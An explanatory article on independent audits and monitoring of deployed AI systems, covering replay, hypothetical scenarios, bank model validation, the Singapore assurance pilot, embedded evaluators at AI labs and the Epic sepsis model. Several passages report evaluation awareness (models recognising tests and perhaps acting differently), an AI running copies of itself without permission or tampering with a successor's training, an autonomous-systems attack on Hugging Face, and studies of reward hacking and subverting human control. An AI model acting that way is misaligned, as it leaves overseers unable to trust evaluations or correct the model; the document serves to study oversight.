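# Independent audits of deployed AI models with replayed past cases and hypothetical scenarios

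## What does it mean to audit a deployed model, and how is that different from monitoring it?

An independent audit of a deployed AI model is a test of an AI system already in use, run at a set time and against stated criteria by people who neither built the system nor answer to those who did. The audit covers the model and whatever surrounds it in real use, such as its prompts, tools, thresholds and filters. An auditor can run the system on past cases, give it invented ones, or attack it. Organisations that use AI also rely on continuous monitoring, which measures a system's live inputs, outputs, errors and complaints. Audits and monitoring produce different evidence, though many writers use the two words interchangeably.

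### One alert model, examined four ways

Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn nurses that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every hour, the hospital's software sends each patient's chart to the model, which returns a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the nurse's phone buzzes. In this invented example, the hospital admits 20,000 patients a year, and 600 of them develop sepsis.

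An auditor might start by giving the model last year's patient charts hour by hour, with only the entries that existed at each hour. She counts how many of the 600 sepsis patients it flags before their doctors diagnosed them, and how many alerts it raises for patients who never had sepsis. This method is called replay, which means giving a model the inputs of a past case and examining what it does with them. The doctors' later diagnosis is her reference answer, the outcome or expert judgment against which she scores a response.

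Last year's patients may not include the kind she worries about most. Beta-blockers, a common type of heart drug, slow the pulse, so they can hide a racing pulse, which is one of the warning signs of sepsis. To test this, she writes a hypothetical scenario, an invented case that shows how the model behaves in a chosen situation. The patient is a woman who gave birth two days ago, takes beta-blockers, and has an infection and a normal pulse. She can write two versions of the case, with and without the drug, and compare the model's scores. An invented patient has no real diagnosis, so the reference answer has to come from doctors who read the chart and agree on whether the model should raise an alert.

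In a challenge exercise, which many practitioners call red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail, choosing each attempt based on how the system responded to the last. For example, a nurse and an engineer might enter a temperature in Fahrenheit where the software expects Celsius. If the software rejects it, they might try a late laboratory result, then a note copied from another patient's chart. An auditor can instead use a set of written scenarios fixed before the test begins.

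Meanwhile, the hospital's own staff watch a dashboard that shows the number of alerts per day, the share of charts with missing laboratory values, the share of alerts that nurses dismiss, and the sepsis cases that came without a warning. This is continuous monitoring, and one of its main purposes is to catch drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or in how its outputs relate to outcomes. If the laboratory buys a new analyser that reads slightly high, the inputs drift, and staff can see the shift within days. If doctors begin giving antibiotics earlier, the inputs may look much the same even though patients who score 0.8 now develop sepsis less often. Staff can detect this second kind of drift only once they know what happened to the patients.

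### Who chooses the cases

Monitoring covers the cases that arrive. An auditor chooses the cases, and so can include rare ones and ones that have not happened yet.

Suppose recent childbirth, beta-blockers and infection occur together in one of every 10,000 admissions. The hospital would see two such patients a year on average, and none in about one year in seven. Even with a perfect dashboard, it would take many years to learn whether the model handles these patients well, whereas an auditor can write 200 hypothetical cases like theirs in a week.

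If the model misses 60 of the auditor's 200 invented patients, that 30% is not its failure rate on the wards, because she decided how many of these patients to include. To estimate how many the model would miss in a year, she multiplies 30% by the number who really arrive, two a year, and gets 0.6. The arrival rate comes from hospital records, and the estimate holds only if her invented patients resemble the real ones. Replay falls between hypothetical scenarios and monitoring, because its cases really occurred but the auditor picks which of them to run. She can also run the current model on patients from before the hospital bought it. Auditing and monitoring can each catch some failures that the other misses.

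The terminology is not settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, defines monitoring as any type of measurement after deployment, "potentially 'continuous'", which would include every audit described above. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that auditing itself should become a continuous statistical check on whether a system breaks its constraints. Both usages are reasonable, but they obscure who picked the cases, and a reader needs to know that to understand what a failure rate refers to.

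### Model or system, before release or after

The sepsis model could do very well when replayed alone while patients still die without a warning, perhaps because blood results reach the live software four hours late or nurses get so many alerts that they mute their phones. An audit of the model tests how it turns a chart into a score, but an audit of the whole deployed system also has to test the data feed, the threshold, the phone and what the nurse does next. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that failures often start in data collection or in the connections between components, which a benchmark score for the model doesn't measure. Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Replaying cases through the model alone mostly tests functionality.

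An audit report should state exactly what the auditor tested. Finding that a model detects 70% of sepsis cases is different from finding that the hospital's alert system gets a nurse to the bedside in 70% of sepsis cases.

The timing of a test also matters. Developers commonly test a model before release, but Rao and colleagues call those tests valuable but limited, since most take place in controlled settings without the variety of real users. Generative models can also produce different outputs from the same input, so one acceptable answer is weak evidence that the next will be acceptable. And some models have detected that they were being evaluated. This is called evaluation awareness, and it raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

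A test during use can draw on the hospital's real patients, its current threshold and the workarounds its nurses have invented. But it covers only one version of the system in one period, so if the vendor updates the model the following month, the finding applies to software that is no longer running. Faults are also harder to fix once the model is in use. Vadlamani and colleagues note that corrections to a live system have to come quickly, which usually rules out retraining the whole model.

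An audit also needs its criteria stated in advance. The standard example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the tool's past predictions and reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

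Both can be true of the same data. Suppose a high score means a 60% chance of reoffending and a low score means a 20% chance, in two invented groups of 100 people. In the first group, 75 people score high, and 30 of them do not reoffend. Of the 25 who score low, 20 do not reoffend. So 30 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, or 60%, have a high score. In the second group, 25 people score high, and 10 of them do not reoffend. Of the 75 who score low, 60 do not reoffend. So 10 of the 70 people who do not reoffend, or about 14%, have a high score. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but the rate of false alarms is about four times as high in the first. More data would not have settled the argument, because the two sides were applying different criteria.

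### The origin in bank model validation

Much of this practice comes from banking, where banks have long used models to set loan terms, trading limits and capital reserves. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7. Regulators had already written about validation and back-testing. SR 11-7 also covered how banks develop, use and govern models, and it became the common reference for US banks.

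Back-testing is the closest precursor to replay. The Federal Reserve defined it as comparing a model's forecasts with actual outcomes over a period that the developers had not used to build the model. The usual example is value-at-risk, a daily forecast of the loss that a bank's traders should exceed on, for example, only one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, a correct model should produce about 2.5 such days. If the days are independent, ten or more would occur by chance about three times in 10,000, so a bank that counts ten has good reason to distrust its model. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), which contains the full text that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017, also calls for banks to check whether the bad days cluster. If the only three bad days fell in one week, the total would be close to what the bank expected, but the forecasts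 could still be failing in just the conditions where the bank needs them.

The same text covers methods similar to the others. Banks should test models on extreme inputs and on scenarios "outside the range of ordinary expectations", and should change inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply. Monitoring begins when a model enters business use, and it includes a record of overrides, which are cases where staff ignore or reverse the model's output. In the hospital, the alerts that nurses dismissed are overrides. The FDIC also gave a reason not to rely on live results alone. In calm periods, risk estimates can become too optimistic, and the available data may contain little of the stress that would expose a weakness.

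The other lasting idea in SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The regulators said this requires incentives, competence and influence. A skilled reviewer whose bonus depends on the model's approval has the wrong incentives, and one whom management ignores has no influence. The regulators wanted validators who hadn't built the model and had no stake in whether it was approved. Such validators are often bank employees who ultimately report to the same executives as the developers, in which case their review is not an independent audit as defined at the start of this section.

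On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It keeps the three components of validation:

- conceptual soundness, a review of the model's design, assumptions and data
- outcomes analysis, the comparison of outputs with what really happened, which includes back-testing
- ongoing monitoring, the check that the model still performs as expected while products, clients and markets change

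The new text gives much less detail on how to do any of this. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, notes that the detailed passages on value-at-risk back-testing and on overrides are gone, and that the independence of validators gets less weight. The agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the validators' place in the organisation. This view has some merit, since the 2011 text also said that independence is not an end in itself. But an outsider can check whom validators report to much more easily than how rigorous their review is.

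SR 26-2 is also not enforceable. A bank that departs from it will face no supervisory criticism for that alone, though the Federal Reserve reserved the right to act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's own notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced a coming request for information on how banks use both.

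The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI. The framework suggests that examiners rank systems by what could go wrong rather than by technical sophistication, so a simple program that can send payments may need more scrutiny than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and that the framework sets no enforceable standards. Neither SR 26-2 nor the framework requires a bank to have outsiders test its chatbot.

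### When there is no outcome to score against

Back-testing suits value-at-risk because a reference answer is available when the market closes each day. The sepsis model's predictions can also be checked against a reference answer, but it comes later and depends partly on a doctor's judgment. Many tasks that people give to language models have no reference answer.

Suppose the hospital adds a chatbot that answers patients' messages. Last year a patient wrote that her wound was red and asked whether to worry, and a nurse replied. An auditor can replay the question, but it's unclear what she should compare the chatbot's answer with. Many answers could be acceptable, and the nurse's may not have been a good one. The record may show that the patient recovered, but that was after she read the nurse's message, and nobody knows what she would have done after reading the chatbot's. Some language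 tasks have checkable answers, such as copying a dose from a chart or writing code that must pass a test, but advice, summaries and conversation mostly don't.

The auditor then needs a grader, a person or model that decides whether each response is a failure under her written definition. She might, for example, define failure as any reply that doesn't tell a patient with signs of spreading infection to see a doctor. Human graders with medical training are slow and expensive. A language model can grade thousands of replies in an afternoon, but its grading errors become errors in the audit's result, and Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits an AI auditor.

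Those errors matter most when failures are rare. If 20 of 2,000 replies are dangerous, a grader that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless replies will flag about 58 in all. The measured failure rate would be 2.9% when the true rate is 1%, and roughly 40 of the 58 flagged replies would be fine. Doctors could read all 58 in a morning and throw out the false alarms. To find the two dangerous replies that the grader missed, they would have to read the other 1,942, though reading a sample would let them estimate how many it missed.

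## Who runs these audits, with what access, and in what steps?

Specialist testing firms, university researchers, government institutes and nonprofit laboratories all audit AI systems. The system's owner decides how much access they get, which limits what they can learn. Any confidentiality terms they accept in return for that access limit what the public learns.

Singapore has published a detailed account of how ordinary organisations go through an audit. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 testing firms. The applications included an airport's chatbot, a bank's email writer and a tool that screens job candidates. Nine were in full production, seven were open to a limited group of users, and one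 was still in testing. The rules required each tester to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application, and to test the whole application as well as the language model inside it.

The organisers wanted to learn how people choose and run such tests, and did not ask for the results. The pilot is therefore good evidence of how audits are done, but it provides almost no evidence of whether the 17 applications worked well.

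### Agreeing what to test

An audit starts with an agreement about which harms matter. In the pilot, each deployer named the risks that worried it most, and the testers tested for some of them. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for public agencies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about replies that offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities. Standard Chartered, whose application drafts emails to wealthy clients, worried that a draft might break the rules on investment advice. Both applications could run on the same language model, and testing that model alone would probably miss both problems.

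Some pairs started from a long published list of AI risks and ranked them. Others asked the deployer and the people affected what would cause serious harm. The AI Verify Foundation found the second approach faster, though a company that uses it may later have to justify the risks it left out.

The auditor then has to turn each harm into something she can count, which is difficult. Many testers score a summary for "faithfulness" to its source, but AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* points out that the word can mean either that the source supports every statement or only that it contradicts none of them. If a patient's file never mentions family history, a summary stating that the patient has no family history of cancer would fail the first measure but pass the second.

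Next she records the model and its version, the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model), the documents the model can search, the filters around it, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. In at least two of the Singapore tests, the tester worked in a staging environment, a copy of the application that real users don't use. A copy can differ from the live system, so the record should also include where the test ran. Confidentiality rules kept some testers from seeing system prompts and in some cases limited their access to the application. An auditor who can't see the prompt can still count failures, but if the count later changes, she can't tell whether the deployer rewrote the prompt or the vendor updated the model.

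### Finding cases and fixing the right answers

Thirteen of the 17 pilot participants named finding suitable test data as a major challenge, while no other problem affected more than five. Few had usable historical records. They couldn't use live data from real users during the pilot, and some applications don't keep detailed enough records to make that possible later. Outside researchers who can't get a company's records sometimes replay public chat data instead.

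The testers built many of their cases. They simulated unusual situations for ten of the applications, used application-specific test sets for nine, attacked seven, and ran standard benchmarks on five, often combining methods. Resaro, a testing firm, took 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant and introduced missing values, wrong numbers and logical errors. Verify AI had a language model write questions from the same document that a road safety chatbot searches for its answers. This method produces thousands of questions with little effort, but the document probably answers nearly all of them. Real drivers also ask about things the document doesn't cover, and the chatbot should then say so.

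Most testers ran a few hundred cases, but two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the audits took the two teams a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, much of it spent deciding what to test.

Changi General Hospital was better placed than most because it had old patient records. Its application reads a patient's medical reports, extracts key facts and recommends follow-up checks based on a standard clinical guideline. The hospital worried most about a wrong fact or recommendation for an individual patient. Softserve, the testing firm, could replay the old records, but they did not contain answers in a form that a program could compare with the application's output, so they needed new annotations. A designated medical practitioner advised on what counted as a good result.

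The original plan was to compare the final output with the expert's answer, using a language model to score the summary. Softserve added two checks inside the application. One compared the facts the application had extracted with the expert's list. The other worked out which recommendation followed from those facts under the guideline, a fixed decision tree. Python scripts ran both checks, so neither depended on a language model's judgment.

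A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose a guideline calls for a repeat colonoscopy in three years if the patient had three or more polyps, and in seven years otherwise. A patient's report lists four polyps.

- If the application extracts two polyps and recommends seven years, it has followed the guideline correctly from a wrong fact. The engineers need to fix the extraction.
- If it extracts four and still recommends seven years, the facts are right and the fault lies in the step from facts to recommendation.
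- If it extracts three and recommends three years, the recommendation is right, and a test of the recommendation alone would pass it. But the application has miscounted, and the next miscount could change a patient's care.

A general quality score can hide errors like these. If it weights ten facts in a summary equally, a summary that gets only the number of polyps wrong still scores 90%. The AI Verify Foundation also uses the number of polyps as an example of a fact that may be important enough to invalidate the whole score.

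The auditor should finalize the expert's answers and the pass mark before running any cases. Suppose the hospital and the auditor agree in writing that the application must get the number of polyps right in at least 95% of reports, and it does so in 188 out of 200, or 94%. The application fails. If they hadn't set the mark beforehand, someone could argue that 94% should pass because the handwriting was hard to read.

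### Grading, disputes and the retest

Running the cases is the routine part of an audit, but an application built on a language model can give different answers to the same input. Three of the Singapore participants had trouble repeating their results for this reason. An auditor can run each case several times and report how often the application fails.

The next step is grading the answers. The AI Verify Foundation reports that language models graded answers for 14 of the applications and people did so for 13, but its table has the two figures the other way round. Many testers used both, with people checking a sample of the model's grades.

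That check can mislead if it measures only how often the grading model and the people agree. Suppose doctors find 10 dangerous replies in a sample of 200. A model that approves every reply would agree with the doctors on 190, or 95%, but miss all 10 dangerous ones. The auditor needs to know what share of dangerous replies the model catches, and 10 are too few to give more than a rough estimate.

A grader may also favour answers from a model like itself. Leigh Bates of the accounting firm PwC raises this risk in an essay published with the pilot's findings, but says PwC has not seen it in its own assessments. PwC has built testing tools around language-model graders, so it has a commercial interest in finding no such bias. Bates still recommends that human experts test a smaller sample of scenarios to check that the grader works as intended.

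Some grades will be open to dispute. The hospital might review the 12 failures in the polyp test and argue, correctly, that the expert had misread the report in four of them. The score then rises to 192 out of 200, or 96%, and the application passes. But nobody has checked the 188 passes for similar mistakes, and a review of only the failures can raise the score but never lower it. The auditor should have a second expert re-read both the failures and a random sample of the passes, ideally without telling that expert which are which.

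The auditor's report then states what she tested, how, and what she could not test. If she found a serious flaw, she must also decide whom to tell first. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce, for example, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* under which it gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities. It defines these as problems that are reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, open to harmful exploitation in the near term, and fixable by a specific technical change. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour, such as flattering users, in a separate category because they have no single bug for an engineer to patch.

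The last step is a retest, in which the auditor reruns the cases that passed as well as those that failed, since a fix can break something else. The pool of old cases can grow with each audit, and successful attacks often go into it. But a developer that has seen the failures can fix those exact cases without fixing the general fault, so the auditor also needs new cases of the same kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists other occasions for retesting, including a major model update, a new tool such as web search, and outside research that lets users get more out of an existing model.

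Two auditors who follow all these steps may still disagree. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants wanted standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same outcome, and an accreditation scheme for testers. Some participants sell testing and would benefit from accreditation, but so would buyers who can't tell a careful audit from a careless one. The foundation released voluntary testing guidelines for consultation and had already signed up the first members of another cohort.

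### What the auditor can see

An auditor with only the public interface can send messages and read replies, like any other user. She can find harmful answers this way, but she doesn't know what instructions the deployer has given the model, and she may not notice when the vendor replaces it. She may also be taking a legal risk. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer offered outside researchers comprehensive protection, and that company policies often discouraged their work. As a result, according to Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), many researchers keep quiet about the flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The paper proposes a standard report form and a central body to pass each report to every company it concerns.

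Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. A company that sees the questions could train its next model on them, and high scores would then mean very little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluation has to protect both the developer's system and the evaluator's unused test questions.

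Logs let an auditor see what real users asked and what happened between a question and its answer. Softserve's extra checks at Changi depended on seeing the intermediate facts. The testing firm Advai attacked Checkmate, a service that checks facts and possible scams through a series of automated steps. Advai could target its attacks better because it knew how each step passed its output to the next. Four of the Singapore participants said that a lack of such detail about the application's inner workings limited their testing.

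Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor who can read these traces may find a passage noting that the case looks like a test. She would then have less reason to trust a good result. If the trace doesn't mention a test, the model may still have recognised one. Apollo Research (2026), which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in May that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a reason to give outside evaluators deeper access. This includes white-box access, which lets them examine the model's internal workings as well as its words.

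An auditor can also work inside the company, where she may be able to examine earlier versions of the model, the training data, the company's monitoring and its internal test results, and talk to the people who run them. This is the most expensive kind of access for both sides, and it usually comes with the most conditions.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators of the most advanced models often received only the final checkpoint, the version the company was about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gives three reasons why this access is not enough.

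The first concerns timing, because companies use new models internally, often long before release, and Apollo thinks some of the most severe risks may arise then. For instance, a model could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it.

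Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. The nurses muting their phones in the sepsis example was one such risk. The last reason is evaluation awareness.

Apollo was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator when it made this case, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its timing argument still seems hard to answer, because no test at release can prevent harm that happened before release. Evaluation awareness is a weaker reason for embedding, because a model may recognise a test just as easily when the evaluator works inside the company. An embedded evaluator may, however, be able to compare the model's behaviour under test with records of its ordinary internal work. The case for embedding applies mainly to companies that develop advanced models. A hospital that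 buys a chatbot has no training run to inspect, and most of the harm it fears would come from patients using the finished product.

In September 2026 several leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that this commitment might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on real decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, had described a more modest role, in which outside assessments confirm a company's own evaluations, add methodological independence and supplement its expertise "where appropriate".

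On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

- Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.
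- METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It will look in particular for failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended.
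- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

Critics compared these terms with the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators had very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

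Transluce agrees with the critics about the label. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable to" an employee's. It is still much more than an outsider normally gets, since it includes raw reasoning traces, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally.

### Who pays, who picks the cases and who may redact

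The Singapore pilot required the tester and the deployer to be separate organisations. This requirement is weak, because a firm could easily meet it while hoping to win more work from the bank whose chatbot it is testing.

Money is the most familiar conflict of interest. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks. METR said it took no payment for an earlier assessment inside Anthropic, another AI developer, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Goodfire's position is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered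 buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company for access. Transluce may ask to see more during the audit, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members. The two plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to avoid conflict with the company. Transluce's main protection against this pressure is its promise to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

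Whoever picks the cases has a large influence on the result. In Singapore, the deployers named the risks, which works better for a hospital that wants to improve its own software than for a public that wants to know whether the hospital has overlooked something. Under METR's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI has selected the training run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Transluce can bring some of its own tests, although OpenAI selected its main subject.

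Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. If it finds something alarming in such a model, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

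Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also let Apollo publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo might be able to verify this from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

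*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include a period to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible when criminals could exploit a flaw, but it mainly protects the company when the finding is that its safety tests are poor.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how redaction can affect a finished report. METR was studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not auditing a deployed model, but the conditions were much like those described above. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as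 fast as before.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the evidence Anthropic removed.

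METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say whether its findings depended heavily on evidence it could not show. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which parts of the argument require trusting METR.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Publishing an unwelcome conclusion under these terms shows some independence, though the public still can't check whether METR made a mistake.

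### Whether companies act on the findings

An audit can meet all these standards and still change nothing. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues gathered 449 outside evaluations of advanced AI models from March 2023 to August 2026. From 1,120 findings, they selected 211 that pointed to a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

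For 154 of the 179 (86%), Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

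The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because it includes every problem they fixed without saying so. A company might fix a flaw quietly to avoid embarrassment, or because its own staff had already found it. Retesting the 154 findings on current models would help show which flaws remain, although a flaw can disappear by accident when a company releases a new model. Until somebody does this, outsiders can't tell how often evaluations lead to repairs.

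The Belfer Center paper compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies more consistent. Legislators and companies have proposed many such rules, but badly designed ones could make matters worse. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), Miranda Bogen and colleagues warn that a poor system could overlook the most important ways harm arises, neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. They cite New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

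A law that required tests only of the released model would miss the internal failures that worry Apollo. A law focused on rogue AI might not help a patient when a hospital's software miscounts their polyps. Some proposals would have private organisations certify that a model meets set requirements. If developers could choose and pay their own certifier, the strictest certifiers would risk losing business, and a company whose product had hurt someone could still cite its certificate in its defence.

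## How is a deployed model tested on past cases?

There are three ways to test a deployed model on past cases, and they can give different results for the same model. The simplest uses the scores that the model produced at the time. In the sepsis example, the hospital's software has stored every patient's hourly risk score, so the auditor can compare those scores with the later diagnoses without running the model. Her result reflects what the live system did, including when laboratory results were late or values were missing. But she can test only the version that was running, and its alerts may have changed how doctors treated the patients.

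An auditor can rerun a hospital's model on stored patient records, which is replay in the strict sense. She can try a new version on last year's patients, or change one input and compare the scores. The hard part is rebuilding each chart as it stood at each hour. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 2 pm and the laboratory returns the result at 6 pm. If the stored record files the result under 2 pm, the rerun gives the model that result four hours before the live system had it. Doctors also correct their notes, and clerks add diagnosis codes after the patient has gone home, so the stored record can include other information the live system did not have at the time.

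In silent running, the model scores live patients but the software hides the scores from staff. The auditor later compares the scores with the patients' outcomes. A hospital can run a new version this way while another version sends the alerts. The inputs arrive as they would in real use, and the silent model can't influence anyone's care. The method is slow because the auditor has to wait for enough patients to develop sepsis. It also can't show whether the silent model's alerts would help patients, since nobody receives them.

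### Sensitivity, predictive value and AUROC

Suppose that over one year the invented hospital's patients and alerts turn out like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 360 | 1,940 | 2,300 |
| No alert | 240 | 17,460 | 17,700 |
| Total | 600 | 19,400 | 20,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, here 360 of 600, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who develop the condition, here 360 of 2,300, or about 16%. A nurse would have to check six or seven flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

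Predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the hospital had 1,200 sepsis cases, and the same model still flagged 60% of them and 10% of everyone else, it would flag 720 patients with sepsis and 1,880 without. Its predictive value would rise to 28%.

Both measures also depend on the alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases but usually causes more false alarms. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half.

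Suppose two patients with sepsis score 40 and 15, and four without it score 30, 12, 8 and 3. Matching each patient with sepsis to each patient without it makes eight pairs. The 40 is higher than all four scores from patients without sepsis, and the 15 is higher than three of them, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scores would give about 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare sepsis is, so a model can have a high AUROC even if most of its alerts are false.

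### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays.

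Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The AUROC was 0.63. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics. These were the patients an alert could most plausibly have helped, and there was one such patient for every 38 flagged stays.

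Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and when it begins.

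Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* included Epic's reply that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false positives, but it would also raise the share of missed cases above 67%, and changing the threshold does not affect the AUROC.

### Detecting what doctors already suspect

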